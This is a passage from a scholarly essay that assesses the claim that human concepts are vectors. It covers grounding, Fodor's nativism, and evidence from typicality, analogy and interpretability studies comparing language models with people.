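A representation is grounded when it is connected to perception, action or things in the world. If a few examples were enough to ground a whole system, the octopus thought experiment would be less of a problem. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could align their representations of colours, and of directions in simple grid worlds, with the real ones after seeing only a few examples. Geometry helps explain this, because a model that already arranges the colours in the right circle needs only the positions of red and yellow to place all the others. Marjieh and colleagues, who recovered the colour wheel from a model's ratings, also found a helix for musical pitch, on which notes an octave apart lie above one another.

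Other features are harder to recover. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's. The ratings agreed most on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, such as emotional tone. They agreed less on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by smell, and least on motor features, such as how much an action involves the foot. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on visual features. So text seems to convey some parts of conceptual roles much better than others, although ratings, like other answers, are only indirect evidence about internal states.

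If the human concept KICK is partly a pattern of movement, a model trained only on text lacks part of that concept. Piantadosi and colleagues cite evidence that movement is part of such concepts, including a study of people with Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder, who had trouble processing action verbs but not concrete nouns.

Piantadosi and his coauthors suggest enriching the vectors. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from pictures paired with text. Training moves the vector for a picture of a coconut towards the vector for its caption and away from those for other captions, so that pictures and text share one space. With such a system, the octopus could at least pick out a photograph of a coconut. Researchers have also placed models of this kind in simulated worlds where they can act. Piantadosi and his coauthors say that this richer training may be enough to ground a system's representations.

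In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the crucial one is reference, which is what makes a vector about coconuts at all. Adding pictures doesn't settle this, because a picture's vector also needs something to make it about coconuts. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it has the right causal and historical connection to it. They think that some language models have such connections, especially those that developers trained further on people's judgments of their answers, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. If they are right, Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't hold for these models, but conceptual role semantics doesn't explain why, because the meaning comes from a link to the world that the relations between vectors don't supply.

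### From language to thought

The 2024 article extends to thought what Piantadosi had already argued about language. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, treats a trained language model as a scientific theory of language. He compares it to the work of a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist can write one equation that contains both possibilities, with a number α that sets the balance between them:

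F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

If the data fit best when α is close to 0, they support the squared version. Adjusting α is therefore a way to choose between theories, and training a language model does the same with billions of numbers. In the resulting theories, grammar and meaning share one vector space, because the position of a word's vector reflects both what the word means and where it can occur in a sentence. Noam Chomsky, by contrast, had long held that grammar is independent of meaning.

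Piantadosi and colleagues argue that because words, phrases and whole sentences can all be points in one space, vectors can also represent definitions and categories that people make up on the spot. But Piantadosi's chapter on Chomsky also argues that language and thought are separate. Many patients with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still reason, do mathematics and find their way around. As further evidence, the chapter cites the language models of the time, which wrote fluently but struggled with logic problems. Models can now prove difficult theorems, which weakens that evidence but doesn't affect the evidence from patients.

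The separation weakens the case for vector concepts, because if people can think without language, a model's success with language is weaker evidence about the format of their thoughts. The chapter claims that virtually all the structure of language can come from a good model of strings, "not directly modeling the world", but Piantadosi and Hill's argument requires the strings to reveal the concepts behind them. Both can be right if text reveals all of grammar and only part of our concepts. It would then be necessary to work out which part. Piantadosi and his coauthors leave this open, and list the exact relation between language and concepts among their outstanding questions.

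### Can anyone learn a new concept?

A theory of concepts also has to explain where they come from. Fodor argued that people can't learn them. Someone who learns GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses has to consider the hypothesis that the things in question are green or triangular, which requires already having the concept. At one stage Fodor held that nearly every concept with a one-word name is innate, including CARBURETOR.

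Representing concepts as vectors doesn't by itself answer this argument, because every point in a space exists before learning begins, and training only selects one. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) accept that the possibilities are there from the start but deny that this makes the concepts innate. They argue that concepts have internal computational structure and can consist of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts, much as a text file consists of bits. They reason that some systems can express every possible computation as an arrangement of very simple parts, so any concept that is a computation has such a description. This doesn't show that people build their concepts that way, though Rule and Piantadosi consider that very likely.

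Rule and Piantadosi also make having a concept a matter of degree. If specifying a concept takes T bits of information, and a learner must get R of them from the environment, the learner already has T − R bits. On this view, learning a concept means reducing R. They illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which they put at about 587,000 bits. A word processor with one unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only 57 bits from its user to put the chapters in order. One with a button for each of 4,850 sentences needs about 52,000 bits, so it already has 91% of the text. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but there they used the natural logarithm instead of base 2.)

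The measure suits vectors, since training can change a network so that it needs fewer cues to retrieve the right vector. But it doesn't account for meaning. By this measure, a word processor with a single button that types the whole book possesses nearly all of the text, even though it doesn't understand any of it. Rule and Piantadosi say that strings are only an illustration and that they take no position on what gives concepts their content.

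Their argument does not depend on concepts being vectors, and they mention the vector article only twice, in passing. They say that recent work on vectors eases some of the problems Fodor found in other theories of concepts, and they cite the article when suggesting that "to paint" is hard to define because the concept consists of computations that nobody has named.

They also say there are strong independent reasons to believe in a language of thought, which was Piantadosi's central hypothesis in *The hypothesis of a language of thought in infancy* (2019). Such a language could run on vectors, but the two views describe a concept very differently. In one language-of-thought model that Rule and Piantadosi discuss, LIFT is CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), a structure whose parts are themselves concepts. In the 2020 theory the parts would be S and K, and in the 2024 article LIFT would be a point in a vector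 space.

All three descriptions could be true at different levels. To show that they are, someone would have to find the structure encoded in a vector that a network has learned. Piantadosi and colleagues leave it to future work to discover how trained networks Church-encode conceptual roles, "if they do at all".

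## Does the evidence from people and language models support the claim?

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can reproduce the main findings behind each of the rival theories of concepts. Those findings mostly come from decades of experiments on people. The evidence that vectors can reproduce them is much more uneven. Some of it comes from models that researchers compared with people's judgments, and some from questions that Piantadosi and colleagues informally asked language models.

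### Typicality

People accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird". They show similar effects even for concepts with strict definitions, such as EVEN NUMBER. A vector space can represent robins as more typical birds than geese by placing ROBIN closer to BIRD than GOOSE is. Piantadosi and his coauthors cite experiments in which similarities between word2vec and GloVe vectors resembled people's similarity judgments. But similarity between pairs of words isn't quite the same as typicality, which a later study tested directly.

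*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from three classic psychology studies, with the vectors in more than 40 language models. It first sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. In each model's best layer, the clusters agreed with the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper then measured the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether the cosines ranked the items by typicality as people had. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model, but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The vectors in these text-generating models therefore roughly capture which things are birds, but the distances between them barely reflect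 which birds people consider typical.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a closer match by giving models descriptions instead of single words. (This is a different team from the one that compared models' and people's ratings of 4,442 words.) They showed the model LLaMA3-70B some descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply the word. With 24 examples it was right 89% of the time. The researchers treated its internal vector for the description as its concept, and compared these vectors with several kinds of human data:

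- Their similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, against 0.46 for an older set of word vectors.
- Assigning each object to the category with the nearest prototype matched people's labels 91% of the time.
- Predicted ratings, such as how fast various animals are, correlated with people's at above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature.
- When people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the vectors predicted 52% of the choices. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 68%. The vectors did worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

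The two studies measured different things, but they also extracted the vectors differently, which probably explains part of the contrast in their results. Piantadosi and his coauthors' scheme allows for different extraction methods, because each task can have its own projection of the stored vectors. A defender can therefore blame any poor result, including the one for typicality, on the use of the wrong projection.

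### Analogies

For relational theories, Piantadosi and his coauthors cite models that bind things to roles, and they treat analogy as a key test. In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to x" by taking the step from A to B and repeating it from C:

x = C + (B − A)

The four points then form a parallelogram. Suppose that "car" is (1, 1), "cars" is (3, 1) and "apple" is (1, 5). The step from "car" to "cars" adds 2 to the first number, so

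apples = apple + cars − car = (1, 5) + (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 5)

The article misprints this example as "apple + car − cars", which gives (−1, 5), a step in the wrong direction.

Vectors from word2vec approximately follow the rule for plurals, but people follow it less well. Piantadosi and his coauthors acknowledge a 2020 finding by Peterson and colleagues that other geometric comparisons capture the analogies people construct better than the parallelogram does. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths had already found, in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), that the rule works better for some relations than for others, and that some of its limits come from the geometry of vector spaces. For example, if people judge an analogy by the distance between the step from A to B and the step from C to D, swapping the two pairs can't change how similar they judge them to be.

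*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that people on average rated language models' analogies above those of other people, and that the models' analogies fitted the parallelogram better. Local similarity (roughly, how close the chosen word is to the words already given) still predicted both sets better than the parallelogram did overall. The researchers suggest that the parallelogram rule failed earlier because people are limited in producing analogies, not because the rule is wrong. The rule may therefore still describe good analogies, but it gives little support to Piantadosi and his coauthors' claim about human concepts, because it describes language models' analogies better than people's.

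They reply that vector spaces can support analogies even if particular examples are less clean than one might hope. This is true, since local similarity is also computed on vectors. But it means that no result from the parallelogram experiments would have refuted the vector view.

### Theories, procedures, definitions and invented categories

The main evidence for the "theory theory" is that people sometimes classify things by what they believe about them rather than by how they look. In support of vectors, Piantadosi and his coauthors cite a model by Doumas and colleagues that learns relations abstract enough to carry over from one domain to another. They also point out that vector symbolic architectures can encode the logic and graphs that other researchers use to model people's theories. But those logic and graph models were often symbolic originally, and being able to translate them into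 vectors doesn't show that people's minds represent theories as vectors.

The human evidence on procedures is that children learn to count, then to do arithmetic and eventually algebra. The article also cites neural networks that learn logic or write programs. These feats of engineering show that networks can hold procedures, but not that they acquire them as children do.

The claim about definitions has better support. People can say that ravioli are small cases of stuffed pasta, although few concepts have strict definitions. Piantadosi and his coauthors treat a definition as something people produce from a vector, not as what the concept consists of. Researchers had already trained networks to turn a word's vector into a definition and a definition into a vector. The experiment by Xu and colleagues tested the second task on a larger scale. As a control, they gave the model a single example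 that paired the description in question with a wrong label, and the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just finding the matching description and repeating its label.

The evidence is thinnest for categories that people make up on the spot, such as things to save from a fire. Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1983 that people quickly and consistently judge some things to be better examples of such categories than others. Piantadosi and his coauthors use the fire example to illustrate their view, but they tested language models on gifts for someone who has just published a book. The answers included a personalised pen, artwork of the book's cover and literary jewellery. They call this informal experimentation and give no scores or comparison with people's ratings. A sensible list shows that a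 model can find members of the category, but not that it rates them as people do. They also cite Lake and Murphy, who asked an image-captioning model for makeshift umbrellas and got pictures of animals sheltering under leaves and mushrooms.

### Newer evidence from inside language models

If many tasks use the same store of vectors, we should be able to find the part of a vector that a given task uses. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for the part that places a thing in a hierarchy, such as Osaka in Japan and Japan in Eastern Asia. They studied four models and five subject areas, including places, people and organisms, using only facts that the models already got right. For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted a linear map, which multiplies the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and adds up the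 results. They then used the map to find a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan" for Japan.

In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations. The researchers also edited vectors by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's. After one edit, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but it still classed LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to make him a tennis player. These edits succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject.

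The hierarchies took up only about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions, which looks a little like the projections that Piantadosi and his coauthors sketched. However, edits learned from one subject mostly failed in another. A model therefore seems to have separate projections for places and for organisms, although the arrangement within each is similar. Sakata and colleagues showed how hierarchies can fit into vectors, but they did not compare the models with people, so their results don't show whether human hierarchies fit into vectors.

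Shani and colleagues compared how efficiently models and people group things. Their score, where lower is better, adds two numbers. The first is how many bits of information naming an item's group gives about which item is meant. If eight animals form two groups of four, naming the group halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit, while four pairs would give 2 bits. The second is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group. Clusters of the models' vectors always scored better than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep richer, less efficient concepts.

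That conclusion is hard to accept, because the distances are between the models' own vectors, and the clustering method works by making the squares of those distances small. Categories that people formed for any other reason would almost inevitably score worse. The weak match on typicality is better evidence that models and people differ.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, used vectors to measure how far people share a concept, which bears on Fodor and Lepore's worry that no two people do. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts, such as PLANT, JACKET and CHESS, in 100 to 150 characters, and used a language model to turn each definition into a vector. The average cosine between the vectors for two people's definitions of the same concept ranged from about 0.57 for PLANT to 0.69 for JACKET.

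Participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of each concept, such as a wild oak or a potted orchid for PLANT. They chose the description closer to their own definition 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked again, they repeated their own choices 89% of the time. Another participant's definition predicted the choice almost as well, at 61%. The vectors therefore capture something about people's concepts, but little of what is personal to each of them. The vectors also represent sentences, so the method would work even if concepts had some other format. Durstewitz and Buehler cite the 2024 article as motivation but do not commit to its claim about what concepts are.

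### Do better models have more human concepts?

Piantadosi and his coauthors listed causal reasoning, compositionality and analogy as weaknesses of language models, relying on papers from 2021 to 2023, including one on GPT-3. The list is out of date. People now prefer models' analogies to other people's. Models also prove difficult theorems, which requires combining ideas in new ways, and fix software bugs, which requires working out what caused them.

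But a model that is better than people at analogies differs from people in that respect. More capable models don't always have more human-like vectors, either. BERT's larger version, with 340 million adjustable numbers, agreed with human categories at least as well as models a hundred times its size. Researchers also can't see the internal vectors of the strongest commercial models, so the evidence about representations comes from weaker models than the evidence about abilities.

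Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, explain the gap with Marr's levels. A model can solve the same problem as people while using different representations and steps, so matching answers can't establish that human concepts are vectors. Shah and colleagues set out four stages for using a model to explain human thought:

1. Adapt the human experiment so that the model does an equivalent task.
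2. State which property of the model corresponds to which human measure, for example that a smaller distance between vectors means a faster response.
3. Compare the results with human data, above all in the conditions that separate rival theories.
4. Compare other models, and altered versions of the same one, to find out which features are needed for the match.

A single model that passes the first three stages shows at most that an explanation is possible, and most of the theory-by-theory case has got no further than this. The fourth stage is also harder for the vector view than for most hypotheses. Swapping one language model for another leaves the vectors in place, so testing whether vectors are needed requires a rival that doesn't use them.

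### Could any finding count against vectors?

Vectors with suitable operations can carry out any computation, so a theory that puts no limits on its vectors and operations can fit any finding. For example, ROBIN could be (1, 0, 0), GOOSE (0, 1, 0) and PENGUIN (0, 0, 1), and the projection for typicality could multiply a vector's three numbers by three weights and add the results. Robins are the most typical birds if the weights are 9, 6 and 2, but penguins are if the weights are 2, 6 and 9. Vectors would have captured typicality equally well if experiments had found that people think of penguins first, so their ability to capture it doesn't explain why robins are typical.

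Piantadosi and his coauthors reply that vectors resemble neural activity more than other universal systems do. This concedes a good deal, because if every universal system can fit the findings on typicality, analogy and definitions, those findings don't favour vectors, and only the resemblance to neural activity is left to support vectors over the other systems.

Brain activity provides some evidence for the claim. Xu and colleagues used LLaMA's vectors to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of objects, and succeeded across much of the visual system. Vectors derived from people's similarity judgments explained more of the activity in the early visual areas, which again suggests that text lacks some visual information. However, a brain that thought in symbols would also produce activity that one could record as a list of numbers, and a language model's vectors might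 predict that too. The experiment shows that the model and the brain share information, but not what format the brain uses it in.

Piantadosi and his coauthors left open what evidence could separate vectors from the alternatives. One approach is to compare what each format provides without additions. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) rates ten mathematical frameworks, including geometry, probability, logic and graphs, on thirteen things that people do with concepts. Geometry, which covers vector spaces, naturally supports five of them: similarity, categorisation, telling close concepts apart, analogy and learning. Probability also naturally supports five, and no other framework naturally supports as many. Geometry can support five more, including composition and generalisation, though they aren't central to it. Inference, communication and grounding require machinery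 from outside geometry.

The ratings are Shani's judgments. A vector symbolic architecture would do better on composition than plain geometry because it adds binding and a list of known symbols, but then those additions explain composition, not the vectors.

Shani also tested nine of the frameworks on how people sort things into categories, and included rivals that don't use vectors. Clusters of a language model's vectors matched the human category for 61% of items, compared with 55% for clusters based on WordNet, a hand-built network of relations between words. When the methods could learn from labelled examples, a simple classifier using the same vectors reached 83%, while rules that defined each category by necessary and sufficient features reached about 55%.

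This is the kind of comparison needed to test the vector view, and the result favours it, particularly since a classifier trained on stored vectors is much like the task-specific projections in the 2024 sketch. However, Shani warns against using the scores to rank the methods, which covered different numbers of items and drew on different data. A language model's vectors contain information from an enormous amount of text, whereas the rules had only lists of features, so the vectors may have scored higher because of the extra information rather than their format.

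In the test, all four methods that relied on the language model's vectors also grouped "crowbar" with birds, while people class it as a carpenter's tool. The model splits the word into pieces, one of which is "crow", and the cosine between "crowbar" and "crow" was 0.74. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "crowbar" were birds. The four methods' agreement is not strong evidence, because they all inherited the error from the same vectors.

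### Brains and childhoods

The appeal to neurons would be stronger if the models learned the way brains do. Piantadosi and his coauthors concede that current models ignore the differences among neuron types, circuits and brain regions. The models also learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Many researchers doubt that brains can do this.

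Language models also need far more text than a child hears. LLaMA3-70B learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need about a million years to hear that much. Shani and colleagues followed a smaller model, OLMo-7B, through its training. At their first checkpoint, the model had processed about 4 billion tokens, more than anyone hears in a lifetime, but its clusters hardly matched human categories.

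Children also learn by acting, looking and talking with people who respond to them. Shah and colleagues therefore warn that a model and a child may learn in different ways even if their progress is similar. They recommend changing the amount, order or kind of training data and checking whether the model's development changes as a theory predicts. The BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on limited amounts of data, is one effort toward such tests.

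A language model trained on trillions of words may get its human-like categories from regularities in text that no child could have found. This possibility weakens the inference from language models to people, because the model's success would then be little evidence of how a child acquires the concept DOG. Human concepts could still be vectors, since a child could arrive at the same kind of representation by another route.
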